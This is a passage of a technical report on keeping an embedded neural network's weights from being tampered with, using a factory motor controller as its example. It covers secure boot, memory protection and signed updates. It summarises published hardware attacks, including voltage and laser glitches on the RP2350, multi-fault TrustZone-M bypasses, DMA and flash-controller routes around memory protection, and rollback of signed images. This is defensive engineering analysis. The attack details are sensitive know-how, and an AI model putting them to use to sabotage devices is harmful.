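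Copying the data into internal memory closes this gap if the device copies first and then checks the copy. If it checked the flash before copying, the attacker could switch chips between the two steps. The RP2350's boot ROM can copy a whole program image to SRAM and check the signature there, so a later switch has no effect. Raspberry Pi advises device makers never to run secure code from external flash. A model compiled into the program is copied and checked along with it, but if the model is in a separate partition, the application has to copy and check it.

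The copy of the 78 kB network would take up 15% of the RP2350's SRAM, leaving enough for the program and the network's intermediate results. A 600 kB network would not fit. The device could instead copy and check such a network one layer at a time, but it would have to repeat the work for every score. A related chip, the RP2354, has 2 MB of flash inside the package, so there is no separate flash chip to unsolder. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* (2025) presents this as a way to save space on the board and makes no claim about security.

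On larger edge chips, an attacker can corrupt the weights in memory without touching the stored copy. In *FATCAT*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) assumed a device that starts only authenticated software and protects the model's weights on disk. They used an electromagnetic pulse during loading to erase a chosen layer of the copy in memory on an Nvidia Jetson Thor, a computer for robots. The damage lasted until the next reload or reset, and the files on disk stayed correct.

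Computing a digest of the copy after loading should catch such a fault. In this experiment, however, the device loaded the weights in FP8, a more compact number format. If a device converts weights as it loads them, the bytes in memory never match the bytes the developer signed, so the device cannot simply compare the two. A developer who wants to check the final copy should therefore convert the model beforehand and sign the result. Microcontroller models usually ship as 8-bit integers already, so the motor controller can check its copy without any change to the model.

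### After start-up

Secure boot ends once the application is running. It verifies that the maker signed the program, but the program may still have bugs. Raspberry Pi acknowledges that the chip's protections can't help if the application leaves a network port open or handles passwords badly.

If an attacker exploits a bug in the motor controller's network software and changes a weight in SRAM, the boot chain will not detect the change, because it checks the model only at start-up, possibly months earlier on a controller that seldom restarts. Later sections cover hardware that could block the write and checks that repeat while the device runs.

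Secure boot still limits what this attacker can achieve. A restart discards the altered copy and loads the signed one. If the attacker also changes the weights in flash to make the tampering last, the next start-up check fails. The attacker has to break in again after each restart, which may be easy if the bug is still there. Restarting the controller every night would be a simple way to limit how long a successful attack lasts, if the factory can spare the motor for a few seconds.

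### Flaws in code that nobody can change

All of this relies on the boot ROM code, which the maker can't correct after manufacture. *Mjolnir* (2026), a paper on finding bugs in roots of trust with AI agents, points out that a flaw in this code persists in every deployed device.

The best-known case is Nvidia's Tegra X1, the chip in the original Nintendo Switch console and in the Jetson TX1, a module for running neural networks on robots and drones. Its boot ROM has a recovery mode that accepts commands over USB. In 2018, researchers disclosed that the ROM code did not properly check the length of one kind of request. Without a laboratory, a person holding the device could use this flaw to overwrite the ROM code's working memory and run a program before the chip had checked any signature. Nvidia could not repair the chips it had already sold. Later consoles came with a fix, but the earlier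 ones remain vulnerable to anyone who can connect to them over USB.

A maker can limit this risk by keeping the ROM small and putting more of the work in a signed program that updates can replace, as Raspberry Pi did with the code that decrypts protected programs on the RP2350. The maker can also include fuses that turn off parts of the ROM, so that a customer who never uses the USB recovery mode can disable it before selling the product. A third option is a circuit for correcting the ROM later, but the one in NXP's LPC55S69 itself became a flaw.

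The manufacturer can change the ROM in new chips. Raspberry Pi revised the RP2350's ROM by altering some of the chip's wiring layers, stopped making the old version and withdrew unsold stock. By then, in July 2025, it had sold more than half a million of its own boards with the old version, and other companies had built it into their products. An update can't replace the ROM in those devices.

### Hardening the boot code against glitches

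ROM code with no bugs can still fail if someone disturbs the chip while it runs. Near the end of a signature check, the processor compares two values and then jumps to the new program or to an error routine. If a brief drop in the supply voltage makes the processor skip that jump, it may run the program even if the values don't match.

Programmers can write boot code so that one skipped instruction is less likely to matter. *Mjolnir* describes how the start-up code of OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust that ships in Chromebooks, checks a value again immediately after a comparison matches it. Code can also represent "valid" and "invalid" as long bit patterns instead of 1 and 0, so that a single flipped bit produces neither. It can also count its own steps to check that it has not skipped any.

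The RP2350 has a redundancy coprocessor for this purpose. It checks that steps ran in the right order, that each function returned to where it started, and that important values are consistent. If it finds a mismatch, it halts all the processors. The boot ROM uses it extensively, but application programmers have to add the instructions themselves. A model check written without them therefore lacks this protection and could be the easiest start-up step to glitch.

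The coprocessor can also insert random delays, which are meant to make a glitch harder to time. In practice they can make it easier, and Raspberry Pi now advises against using them.

The chip has four glitch detectors that reset it when they sense a disturbance. They are off by default. Raspberry Pi recommends turning them on through OTP memory because software could do so only after the processor had started. It acknowledges that the detectors work less well at slow clock speeds. *Shoot on (Core)Sight* (Plin, 2026) describes a further safeguard for the most important settings in OTP memory. The chip stores each of these settings eight times and treats it as set if at least three copies are set. A fault would have to corrupt six copies at once to hide a programmed setting such as "debugging disabled".

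### The RP2350 challenge

Few chip makers have tested such defences in public. In August 2024, Raspberry Pi offered $10,000 to the first person who could read a secret from a locked RP2350. Nobody succeeded within the month, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. In January 2025, Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* announced four winners, and the company paid each of them the full $20,000. Hextree, a security company that Raspberry Pi had hired to evaluate the chip, found a fifth attack outside the contest.

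The secret was a 128-bit number in OTP memory. The target chip had secure boot switched on, and its signed program removed access to the secret each time the chip started. Contestants had some advantages that attackers often lack. Keysight, which tests chips for this kind of flaw, notes in its *Security Highlight* (2025) that Raspberry Pi had published the ROM code and that Hextree had designed a test board with easy access to the power lines.

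The attacks matter to different degrees here, because reading a secret is not the same as tampering with a model. Three of them let the attacker run unsigned code, which could use any weights and thresholds the attacker chose.

Aedan Cullen attacked the moment when the chip reads its security settings from OTP memory, which has its own power supply pin. He interrupted that supply, which left the fuses unchanged but made the chip receive a leftover value in place of the real settings. The chip then started with debugging open on its second pair of processor cores, which secure boot normally disables.

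Marius Muench used the USB bootloader, a part of the ROM that accepts commands from a connected computer. One type of restart runs a program at a given address without checking its signature, and only signed code should be able to request it. A voltage glitch during an ordinary restart command made the processor skip one instruction and perform this unchecked restart instead. The code that receives the command had protection against glitches, but the function that carries it out relied on its inputs already being safe. The glitch detectors missed the attack because the engineers had calibrated them for a 150 MHz clock and the USB bootloader runs more slowly, as Muench, Cullen and colleagues explained in their presentation of *Security through Transparency* (2025), a conference paper with the same title as the company's announcement.

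Kévin Courdesses fired a laser at the chip just before it computed the digest for the signature check. The fault made the ROM code hash a different, validly signed program, and the chip then ran the unsigned one. This is another gap between check and use. Copying the unsigned program into SRAM before the check did not prevent the attack, because the ROM code hashed the wrong data.

IOActive's attack, which images the antifuses with an ion beam, only reveals data, so it does no harm to a model whose start-up check relies on a public key. Muench and colleagues count all five attacks as breaking the chip's secure boot guarantees, but this one does not seem to break them.

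Hextree's attack is harder to classify. It won attention for revealing a secret, but it could also defeat the protection of a model. The ROM code locks parts of the OTP memory as the chip prepares its USB bootloader. Two electromagnetic pulses, each disturbing one instruction, could leave a page unlocked. The attacker could then read and write to that page with what Raspberry Pi calls reasonable reliability. No unsigned code runs at this point, but write access to OTP memory could let an attacker raise a stored limit or add a signing key in an empty slot.

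The five attacks need different access, and the cost estimates come from Keysight.

| Attack | Access to the chip | Estimated cost | What the attacker gained | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cullen | A modified chip and control of one supply pin | Well under $1,000 | Debugging and unsigned code | New revision |
| Muench | The power supply and USB connection | Relatively inexpensive | Unsigned code | New revision, or a fuse that disables this kind of restart |
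| Courdesses | The back of the silicon, exposed by grinding | Under €1,000 with a home-built laser | Unsigned code | New revision |
| IOActive | Opened silicon under an ion beam | $400 to $600 an hour for several days | Stored bits, in pairs | Storing secrets with their complement |
| Hextree | The chip's surface and USB connection | No estimate | Read and write access to locked OTP memory | New revision, or fuses that disable the USB bootloader |

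The new revision, A4, went on sale in July 2025 with a changed boot ROM and new circuitry around the OTP memory. Raspberry Pi did not fix the antifuse imaging, which would affect the memory block itself.

Muench's and Hextree's attacks both used the USB bootloader, and the Tegra X1 flaw was also in a USB recovery mode. Muench and colleagues list complicated boot paths among the lessons of the contest. A maker who updates the motor controller over the network could disable the USB bootloader on every unit and lose little except a convenient way to recover a controller after a failed update.

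Every attack on the list needs physical access. Keysight takes this as a sign that the chip has no obvious software flaws, which is encouraging for a device whose main threat comes over the network. But the evidence is weak, because the contest tested the chip and its ROM, not the large network program a real product would run.

The contestants needed only one successful glitch to read a secret, but a saboteur with physical access who wants a motor controller to keep running altered weights would have to repeat the glitch at every start or find a way to make a lasting change during the first one. Unsigned code that starts after a glitch is gone at the next restart, when the signed program comes back. Keysight considers repeating the glitch realistic for the two voltage attacks, because someone could build a modchip, a small circuit that stays in the device and injects the fault each time.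 Such circuits typically cost less than $100.

Raspberry Pi admitted that it had overestimated the effectiveness of its glitch detectors, the difficulty of injecting several faults and the cost of laser attacks. Microchip disclosed in *PSIRT-151* (2026) that voltage glitches could bypass the boot protections of its SAMA5D4 processor and let an attacker run external code. It advised keeping people away from the processor's power supply. Keysight, which simulates such faults for chip designers, often finds about 20 ways for a fault to succeed in 20 lines of code.

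### A laser attack on the revised chip

Plin has since broken the A4 revision's security too, reopening the debug port on a chip that had secure boot enabled, debugging permanently disabled and the glitch detectors at their highest sensitivity.

The attack targets a single register that can override the "debugging disabled" setting while the chip runs, without changing the fuses. The chip stores the setting eight times, but the register has no comparable protection. Plin first located the register roughly by photographing the faint infrared light that transistors give off when they switch. A laser scan of that area then found two spots, less than two thousandths of a millimetre apart, where pulses switched on the bits for debugging one of the processor cores. After this preparation, regaining access took as little as five seconds, and the access lasted until a full reset of the processor.

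Debug access after a normal start did not reveal the test secret, because the signed program had already locked it. Plin then restarted the chip in a rescue mode that never runs the signed program, reopened the debug port and read the secret. The same method would bypass any protection that the application itself sets up, including a lock on the weights.

The signature check still worked, so the chip would still reject a forged program. But the reopened port gives access even to the memory that secure software uses, so an attacker could presumably overwrite the motor controller's weights in SRAM after they passed the check. Plin concludes that firmware can't fully prevent the attack, because the attacker can stop the processor before the firmware reacts.

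The practical threat is smaller than that suggests. Plin tested one chip, had to open its package, and used equipment worth about $250,000. To sabotage a working controller, an attacker would need to open its chip without breaking it. They would also need to bring the laser to the factory, or take the controller away and return it while it still had power, because a cold reset would close the debug port again. But laser equipment has become cheaper before, as Courdesses showed, and Plin has now published where on the chip to aim the laser.

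Raspberry Pi has run a second challenge, in which contestants have to extract an encryption key by measuring the chip's power consumption. There was still no winner in early 2026, and Raspberry Pi made the task easier and moved the deadline to 31 October 2026 (*RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2*). A successful attack would let someone read an encrypted model but not sign a different one.

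## Memory protection while the device runs

Secure boot checks nothing after start-up, so hostile code that gets in later can try to change a weight in SRAM with a single memory write. Hardware that checks the address of each write before it goes through can block the change.

### An Arm memory protection unit

Suppose the start-up code copies the weights to SRAM, checks them there, and sets up an MPU region that covers them and allows only reading. The hostile store then goes as follows:

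1. The processor works out the address of the weight.
2. The MPU compares this address with its table of regions and finds the one that covers the weights.
3. That region does not allow writing, so the store never reaches the memory.
4. The processor interrupts the program and jumps to a fault handler, which can end the task or restart the device.

The network still works when the memory protection unit (MPU) makes its weights read-only, because it never writes to them. Tan and colleagues list the small number of MPU regions among the limitations of Cortex-M chips, but a model stored as one block needs only one region.

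After start-up, any privileged code can change the table, but unprivileged applications cannot. An attacker who controls the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, can therefore delete the rule that protects the weights and then write to them. Arm's MPU has no lock bit to prevent this, although some chip makers add one outside the processor core.

Tan and colleagues found that 1,773 of 1,797 firmware samples did not use a memory protection unit (MPU). Even where firmware uses an MPU, software bugs can remove its protection. FreeRTOS, a small operating system for microcontrollers, had a flaw that let any code make itself privileged.

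### RISC-V and the lock bit

RISC-V, an open processor design, has a similar unit called physical memory protection (PMP). The most privileged level in RISC-V is machine mode, and applications can run in a restricted user mode on chips that have one. According to *Model theft attack against a tinyML application* (Porsia, Ruospo and Sanchez, 2024), machine mode has full access to memory by default, but each PMP register has a lock bit. Setting this bit applies the register's rule to machine mode too and prevents anyone from changing the rule until the next hardware reset.

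If the start-up code locks a read-only rule over the weights, the PMP blocks any write to them and raises an exception, even when the write comes from hostile machine-mode code rather than an application. Trying to change the rule first has no effect. Restarting the chip clears the lock, but the start-up code then sets it again.

The PMP applies the lowest-numbered rule that matches an address. If the locked rule is number 5 and number 0 is still free, hostile machine-mode code can use number 0 to allow writes to the same addresses. The start-up code should therefore put the locked rule first or lock every rule ahead of it.

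Porsia and colleagues tested a chip without physical memory protection (PMP). The chip, an open-source RISC-V microcontroller for edge devices called X-HEEP, ran a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. They deliberately left an overflow bug in the code that receives commands over a serial cable. Code injected through that bug copied out the whole data memory, including the model, after a search that could take about half an hour. They only stole the model, but nothing on the chip would have stopped the same code from overwriting it.

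One proposed remedy is to run the network in machine mode and the command software in user mode, with a PMP rule that lets only machine mode access the model. This would stop a thief who got in through the command software, but it would also give the large inference library full privileges. If the goal is only to prevent tampering, a locked rule that makes the weights read-only for all software is simpler, and the inference library can then run without privileges.

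### TrustZone-M and its two maps

TrustZone-M checks which world an access comes from before the MPU checks its permissions. Two units assign addresses to worlds. The chip maker fixes the implementation-defined attribution unit (IDAU), while secure-world code can set the security attribution unit (SAU), as *Efficient Control Flow Attestation by Speculating on Control Flow Path Representations* (2025) describes. If the two units assign an address differently, the stricter assignment applies.

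*Oops..! I Glitched It Again!* (Saß, Mitev and Sadeghi, 2023) reports that on most chips the IDAU uses a single bit of the address to decide whether it is secure, so 0x20001000 is non-secure and 0x30001000 is secure. If the weight is at 0x30001000 and hostile code in the non-secure world tries to overwrite it, the processor blocks the store because the address is secure, even if the code is privileged. If the address were non-secure, the processor would check the MPU next. *TRACES* (2024), a paper on auditing such devices, explains that each world has its own MPU and that non-secure code can't access the secure MPU's settings.

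Only secure-world code can change the SAU's regions, and it can do so at any time. Non-secure code can call the secure world only at entry points the secure world has marked. The weights are therefore safe from a compromised non-secure kernel as long as the secure world has no exploitable bug.

| Rule that protects the weights | Who can change it after start-up | Compromised application | Compromised kernel |
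|---|---|---|---|
| Arm MPU region | Any privileged code in the same world, and the secure world if there is one | Stopped, if it runs unprivileged | Not stopped |
| PMP rule without the lock bit | Machine-mode code | Stopped, if it runs in user mode | Stopped only if it runs below machine mode |
| PMP rule with the lock bit | Nobody until a reset | Stopped | Stopped |
| TrustZone-M secure region | Secure-world code | Stopped | Stopped, if it runs in the non-secure world |

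TrustZone-M stops non-secure code from reading secure memory as well as writing to it, so a network in the non-secure world can't use weights that the SAU protects. The SAU can't make a region read-only. Only the non-secure MPU can do that, and a hostile non-secure kernel can change the MPU's settings.

### Accesses that bypass the processor

An MPU or PMP checks only memory accesses by its own processor core. Other circuits on the chip can also write to memory. The most common is the direct memory access (DMA) controller, which copies data without occupying the processor. Hostile code that can't write to the weights itself may be able to instruct the DMA controller to do so, and the MPU will check only the code's write to the controller's settings, which is permitted.

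Larger processors filter DMA transfers with a dedicated unit that Cortex-M lacks. Some chip makers have added their own filters, but Tan and colleagues found NXP's filter on only some of its latest devices. On a chip without a filter, the device maker can at least block applications from accessing the DMA controller's settings and have trusted code check every transfer request.

Chips with TrustZone-M usually have filters on the bus, the wiring that connects the processor to memory and peripherals. Saß and colleagues describe units that label each transfer from an ordinary DMA controller with the world it belongs to. A memory protection controller divides the memory between the worlds, and its map has to agree with the SAU's. If the SAU marks the weights as secure but the memory controller marks them as non-secure, the processor's store to them fails but the DMA transfer goes through.

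Neural accelerators need the same filters, because they fetch weights and write intermediate results without going through the processor. Software in the non-secure world usually manages the accelerators, as Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026) note in *VECODI*, a paper on protected inference for microcontrollers. A non-secure accelerator can read only non-secure memory, so its weights must be stored in memory that a hostile kernel can also reach. Assigning the accelerator to the secure world solves this but adds its driver to the trusted computing base. Another solution is to keep the weights in flash, which an ordinary write over the bus can't alter.

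Attackers can also reach memory through a chip's debug circuits, even without connecting a cable. On some chips, software on one processor core can debug another. Tan and colleagues cite a flaw where this feature ignored the privileges of the core doing the debugging, which gave non-secure code access to secure resources. The external debug port needs its own setting for secure memory, because MPU permissions don't restrict a debugger that can reach the whole bus.

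### Guarding the flash controller

A memory protection unit (MPU) region that makes the weights read-only does not stop a hostile program from changing them through the flash controller. To erase a page, for example, software typically writes the page's number and an erase command to the controller's registers, the memory locations used to operate it. The controller then erases the page, so the program never writes to the addresses that the MPU region protects.

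The registers therefore need protection as well as the weights. Guarding only the erase command is not enough. Erasing typically sets every bit of a page to 1, and programming turns chosen bits to 0. If a chip allows the same location to be programmed again, an attacker could change a weight code from 50 to 0 without erasing it.

If the device never writes to its flash between restarts, the start-up code can lock the flash controller until the next reset. If the model will never change, a permanent flash lock would also work. Many devices write to flash while they run, for instance to save logs or settings. In that case, the motor controller could assign the flash registers to the secure world, which would provide the application with a routine that saves data but rejects writes to any page holding the model.

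To protect the model, that routine must reject any request that starts on a log page and extends into the model, and it must not offer a command that erases the whole chip. The maker should also put the logs and the model on different pages, because the controller can't erase less than a page at a time.

### Three places for the model

The arrangement with the least overhead keeps the weights in flash memory that all software can read but none can write. The processor reads them in place during inference, so it needs no second copy and no switch between the secure and normal worlds. But the intermediate results and the score stay in ordinary SRAM, where hostile code can change them.

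The second option puts the whole network in the secure world, which also protects the results. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *IP Protection in TinyML*, built such a system, STML, on a microcontroller with 512 KiB of flash and 256 KiB of SRAM. They tested seven networks. When a network fitted in the secure world's memory, running it there added 0.0026% to its running time on average. When it didn't fit, a fixed, even split of memory added 15%, mainly because the device had to encrypt data and move it to and from an SD card.

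The size of a network's weights does not reliably predict whether it will fit. Two of the seven networks were for anomaly detection, the motor controller's task. Each needed about 328 kB of flash, but one used 11 kB of SRAM for its working data and the other used 120 kB. A maker who wants to run a network in the secure world may do better to choose one that uses little SRAM than to develop elaborate memory management.

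STML also adjusts the division of memory while the device runs, and Wang and colleagues report that their optimised version cuts the overhead by 40%. Part of this reduction came from replacing some of the network's layers with less demanding ones, rather than from making the security more efficient. A maker who has already tested a model would have to retrain and test it again after replacing those layers.

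Wang and colleagues designed STML to prevent theft, but keeping the network in the secure world also blocks writes from the non-secure world, which protects most of the model from tampering. The part on the SD card may not be protected, because the attacker in their threat model can reach the card from the non-secure world, and they describe encrypting the data but not checking it for changes.

Like SecureQNN, *SelTZ* (2024) protects only part of a network, but it splits individual layers. It puts the most sensitive of a layer's weights W and biases b in the secure world (s) and the others in the normal, non-secure world (n). For an input x, each world computes its own part and the secure world adds them:

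output = (Wₙx + bₙ) + (Wₛx + bₛ)

This reduced the success rate of an attack that guesses whether a particular record was in the training data. The rate fell from over 90% to nearly 50%, no better than chance. But hostile code in the normal world can change the output by replacing the first term with any number, without altering the protected weights.

### A third environment

Putting the network in the secure world also creates a security risk, because a bug in the inference code could expose the keys and update software stored there. The third option is to put the network in a separate compartment, which VECODI creates without special hardware.

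Kiri and colleagues call this compartment Shangri-La. The inference program and the model stay in the non-secure world's memory, and a small amount of secure-world code changes the status of that memory at the right moments:

1. At the factory, the maker stores a digest of the inference program and its data in the secure world.
2. Before the first use, the secure world recomputes the digest. If it matches, the secure world marks the memory as secure, so other non-secure software can no longer reach it. It also decrypts any secret part of the model.
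3. For each score, the secure world checks a signed request, switches off interrupts, marks the memory as non-secure again and starts the inference program.
4. When the program finishes, the secure world erases the memory it used for temporary data, marks the program and model as secure again and switches interrupts back on.

The inference program runs in the non-secure state, so a bug in it can't reach the secure world. No other software can run and tamper with the program while interrupts are off, because the chip has only one processor core. The program must not call non-secure routines that the digest leaves out, since a compromised routine would then run inside the compartment.

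The prototype used a 76 kB image-recognition network, about the size of the larger network considered for the motor controller. Inference took 1,161.76 milliseconds with the protection and 1,160.93 without it, an increase of 0.07%. This excludes the 230 milliseconds spent signing a proof of the result, because Kiri and colleagues assumed the comparison system would also have to sign its results. Compared with a device that signs nothing, the proof adds about 20%. Checking and preparing the model took another 77 milliseconds, but a device would usually do this once per session.

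VECODI also saves secure memory. Kiri and colleagues compare it with a design that stores the model encrypted in flash and decrypts all of it into the secure world. That design would need 76 kB of SRAM, but their configuration gave the secure world only 64 kB. VECODI instead decrypts 39 kB into non-secure SRAM and reads the rest directly from flash. Decrypting into SRAM is necessary only because the weights are kept secret. If the motor controller's maker doesn't mind people reading the weights, all of them can stay unencrypted in flash, with no copy in SRAM.

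VECODI has 1,523 lines of secure-world code, over 95% fewer than the 34,865 in the design that runs inference in the secure world. Neither count includes Trusted Firmware-M, on which the prototype runs. With its roughly 117,000 lines included, the reduction is about 22%, though a smaller build of the firmware would raise that figure. The more durable benefit is that the secure-world code stays the same when the maker changes the network.

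For a motor controller, switching off interrupts may be a bigger problem than any of these. While this network runs, interrupts are off for more than a second, so the device can't use one to respond to an emergency-stop signal. A vibration network may be much faster, and Kiri and colleagues suggest a way to allow interrupts in a later version, but a manufacturer would have to resolve this problem before using the design.

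The paper's argument against DMA attacks relies on the memory being marked secure, which it isn't while the inference program runs, so the DMA filter has to keep blocking any transfer that hostile code set up beforehand. The paper's design also blocks access to the model's flash by changing the SAU's regions. A direct write to protected flash failed in testing, but the paper reports no test of an erase command, which the SAU would not recognise as an access to the weights. Unless the flash controller has its own rule for those pages, hostile code might be able to alter the model after the digest check.

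VECODI protects the model's secrecy with encryption. It also limits the number of requests, because a thief can reconstruct a model from enough of its answers. A digest check and a signed proof protect integrity. The proof lets an outside party confirm that the right program and model produced a result. Marking the memory as secure protects both secrecy and integrity.

The proof doesn't protect the motor controller's own relay. VECODI returns the score to the non-secure program that requested it, and a compromised program can replace the score before acting on it. To prevent this, the secure world must check the score and control the relay itself.

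| Placement | What hostile non-secure code can still change | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only flash | Intermediate results and the score | Guarding the flash controller |
| Inside the secure world | The input and any data kept outside | Secure memory, and inference code in the trusted computing base |
| Separate compartment, as in VECODI | The score after the program returns it | No interrupts during inference, plus signing time if someone needs a proof |

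For a small network whose weights aren't secret, read-only flash is a sensible minimum, and the secure world is worth using if it also controls the relay. A separate compartment makes more sense when the inference code is large or comes from another company.

### When the barrier fails

All of these designs trust the secure world, and its code has had bugs. Tan and colleagues list one in Trusted Firmware-M, where a function callable from non-secure code could write outside its intended memory. The reported consequence was a leak of secure data, but such a write would also be useful to someone trying to alter the weights. Tan and colleagues also found flaws in the switch between the secure and non-secure worlds, including one that an attack uses to gain privileges within the non-secure world. Those privileges would let an attacker bypass a rule in the non-secure MPU, but not the protection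 of a secure region.

A device can be misconfigured even if its code is correct. *SMARM+* (2026) cites studies in which careless configuration and poor division of peripherals between the secure and non-secure worlds led to practical attacks on TrustZone-M devices. Some peripherals can't be assigned to the secure world, and *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (2025) points out that both worlds can always access them. A device maker should therefore check that the flash and DMA controllers are not among these peripherals before choosing a chip.

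An SAU has at most eight regions, which also limits how much a maker can protect. On VECODI's board, Trusted Firmware-M uses five and VECODI uses the other three, leaving none for a second protected model. Extra hardware can undo a correct configuration. In NXP's LPC55S69, the circuit for patching ROM code let even unprivileged non-secure code change the SAU's regions.

Secrecy can fail without any of these mistakes. In *M-Step*, Rodrigues, Bognar and colleagues (2026) used only software to interrupt secure-world code one instruction at a time and recovered complete RSA keys, which are commonly used for signing and encryption. This doesn't let an attacker write to the weights, but an attacker who steals the key a device uses to sign reports about its model can forge those reports. VECODI's prototype uses a different kind of signature, so the published attack doesn't apply to it directly.

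### Repeated glitches

Secure-world code sets up TrustZone-M at every start, and a voltage glitch can make the processor skip some of those instructions. Chip makers had reason to think that bypassing the protection this way would be hard, because the Security Attribution Unit (SAU) and the bus filters check each access independently, so an attacker has to disable more than one of them in the same start-up. Some NXP chips also store important settings twice and compare the copies.

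Saß and colleagues built a tool that injects several voltage faults in a row and used it on chips from four families. On two NXP families, the LPC55S and RT600, they defeated the duplicated settings with up to four faults and read secure memory from non-secure software. Finding the right timings and carrying out the attack took about a day on average. Attacking the other two, the STM32L5 and the SAM L11, took only some of those faults.

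The attacker needs physical access to the device, must make small changes to its circuit board and must know something about its firmware. Chip makers publish example code for setting up TrustZone-M and encourage customers to use it, so an attacker can work out the timings on a purchased chip of the same model and reuse them on the target.

The demonstration revealed secrets, but non-secure software could presumably also write to memory that the start-up code fails to protect. A saboteur could then use that software to change the motor controller's weights. As with the attacks on the RP2350, lasting sabotage would need a modchip that repeats the glitches at every start.

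Countermeasures are less advanced than the attack. Saß and colleagues propose a software change that would prevent attackers from searching for the timings. Tan and colleagues describe this change as adding random delays, which can backfire, as they did on the RP2350. NXP acknowledged the findings and was working with the researchers on a patch at the time of publication.

VECODI's guarantees exclude physical attacks, which Kiri and colleagues say require separate defences. The VECODI prototype and STML both run on an STM32L5, so they depend on a barrier that Saß and colleagues had already broken on the same family of chips. That risk may be acceptable for a motor controller in a locked cabinet, but the maker of an unattended roadside sensor would need to test the finished board against glitch attacks.

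## Changing the model by authorised update

Hardware that blocks all changes to a model's weights also stops the maker from correcting the model's mistakes. To correct them, the maker needs a way to write to the protected memory, and attackers will try to use it too.

RFC 9124, a 2022 document on update threats from the IETF, which sets many internet standards, states that a firmware update "is, by definition, remote code execution". A device that accepts updates trusts everyone authorised to send them, so the design has to keep that group small and limit what each member can do.

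### From a trained model to a running one

An update needs a signed manifest and a bootloader that can install the new files. *A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026) specifies a manifest for small devices, known as SUIT after the IETF group that wrote it. MCUboot is a widely used open-source bootloader that can install the files (MCUboot, *Bootloader*). It is the default second-stage bootloader in Trusted Firmware-M (Trusted Firmware-M, *Secure boot*).

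Put together for the motor controller, the process goes like this:

1. The developer builds one image from the program, the weights and the thresholds, and tests it as a whole.
2. The developer writes a manifest with the image's digest and size, the type of device it suits and a sequence number, and signs it.
3. The factory's operator decides when to install the update. Moran (2021), in *IoT Firmware Update Architecture*, gives the developer no permission to start one directly.
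4. The controller checks the manifest's signature before parsing the rest, then checks the device type and the sequence number.
5. The controller downloads the image into a spare slot in flash while the old version keeps running.
6. The controller computes the image's digest and compares it with the one in the manifest.
7. After a restart, the bootloader checks the image again and swaps the contents of the two slots.
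8. The new image runs on trial and tests itself.
9. If the tests pass, the new image writes a mark in flash, and the bootloader keeps it. If the mark is missing at the next restart, the bootloader swaps the old image back.

A power cut during the swap does no lasting harm, because the bootloader records its progress and resumes where it stopped. The price is flash. A 300 kB image needs 600 kB for its two slots, plus room for the bootloader. Swapping can also wear out the flash. MCUboot gives the example of a 150 kB image that passes through a 4 kB scratch area rated for 10,000 erasures:

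10,000 / (150 / 4) ≈ 267 updates

That is plenty for a motor controller, and a newer swapping method does without the scratch area.

The trial run was designed to catch bad programs, which tend to crash. A bad model still runs but returns wrong scores, so it would pass a self-test that only confirms the program started. The maker should include a few recordings from healthy and failing motors in the signed image, with the score each one should produce. Twenty recordings of 256 bytes take about 5 kB. Checking the model's scores against these would catch a corrupted or mismatched model, but not one that is wrong about faults nobody recorded.

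By default, MCUboot checks a new image before installing it, but it checks the installed image at later starts only if the device maker turns that on. Another setting makes it check once and store the result, because a check can take one to two seconds on a slow processor. According to MCUboot's documentation, an attacker who can modify the flash after that check could then run an altered image. Saving one or two seconds does not justify that risk on a device meant to detect changed weights.

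The manifest format is nearly a standard. The IESG, the committee that approves IETF standards, approved an earlier draft, and a revision appeared in June 2026. The IETF's *Software Updates for Internet of Things (suit)* status page still listed it in the editors' queue in early September, held up by a missing reference to another document. A maker can use the format now, but the final text could change in small ways.

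### Old versions with valid signatures

A signature normally stays valid for as long as the device trusts the key. If release 8 fixes a bug in release 7, an attacker who kept a copy of release 7 can send it to the controller, which will verify the signature and reinstall the bug. This is called a rollback attack, and it can restore a flawed model as well as flawed code.

To prevent rollback, each signed image carries a security version, and the device refuses any image with a version below its stored counter. SUIT requires a similar check on the manifest's sequence number. The counter must be stored where hostile software can't lower it, and OTP memory is well suited to this because its bits can't be reset once programmed. Trusted Firmware's *Docs* describe an early boot stage that keeps both its public key and its rollback counter there.

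An ordinary binary number won't work as a one-way counter. Going from 1 (01) to 2 (10) means clearing a bit, which OTP memory doesn't allow. The counter can instead be the number of bits that are set:

version 1: 1000…0  
version 2: 1100…0  
version 3: 1110…0

If the factory sets one of 64 bits, the controller starts at version 1 and can reach version 64. Raising the version every month would use up the remaining 63 bits in just over five years. But MCUboot separates the security version from the release number, so the maker can keep the same security version for a small improvement and raise it only when the old release has become dangerous to run. At two increases a year, the 63 bits would last over 31 years, longer than the motor.

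The counter can't use the error correction that normally protects OTP memory, because changing the value would mean clearing some of the check bits, and OTP bits can't be cleared. Storing each bit three times and taking the majority instead needs 192 bits, or eight rows on the RP2350.

The bootloader needs write access to the counter, but the application must not have it. If hostile code in the application set all 64 bits, it still couldn't install anything, but the controller would then reject every genuine image with a lower version, including the one it was running. Before starting the application, the bootloader can prevent this by locking the counter against writes until the next reset.

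### When to advance the counter

The controller should advance the counter only after the new image has passed its trial. For example, if it runs release 7, with security version 3, and receives release 8, with security version 4, the counter should stay at 3 until release 8 passes.

| Moment | Counter | Release 7 | Release 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 3 | Running | Not installed |
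| During the trial | 3 | In the spare slot, still acceptable | Running |
| After a failed trial | 3 | Running again | Back in the spare slot |
| At the first restart after a successful trial | 4 | Refused from now on | Running |

If the bootloader set the fourth bit before the trial and release 8 then failed, release 7 would no longer be acceptable and the controller would have nothing to start. For two of MCUboot's installation modes, the documentation lists "Increase the security counter if needed" as a step just before the image starts. A maker who relies on trial runs should test that the counter increases only after the confirmation.

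Waiting carries a small risk. An attacker who can cut the power during each trial can make the controller return to release 7 every time, which keeps an old bug exploitable. The trial should therefore be short, and the operator should investigate any controller that repeatedly fails to update.

Advancing the counter also makes the spare slot useless as a fallback, because the controller now rejects the image it holds. If the active slot were then damaged, the controller would have nothing to run. The maker can copy the new image into both slots, or keep a small recovery image that only fetches an update. A more cautious maker could ship the new model with the old security version, monitor it in the field for a month, and then raise the version in a second release. The old model would remain installable during that month, which is acceptable if it only misses a rare bearing fault, but less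 so if attackers are already exploiting a flaw in it.

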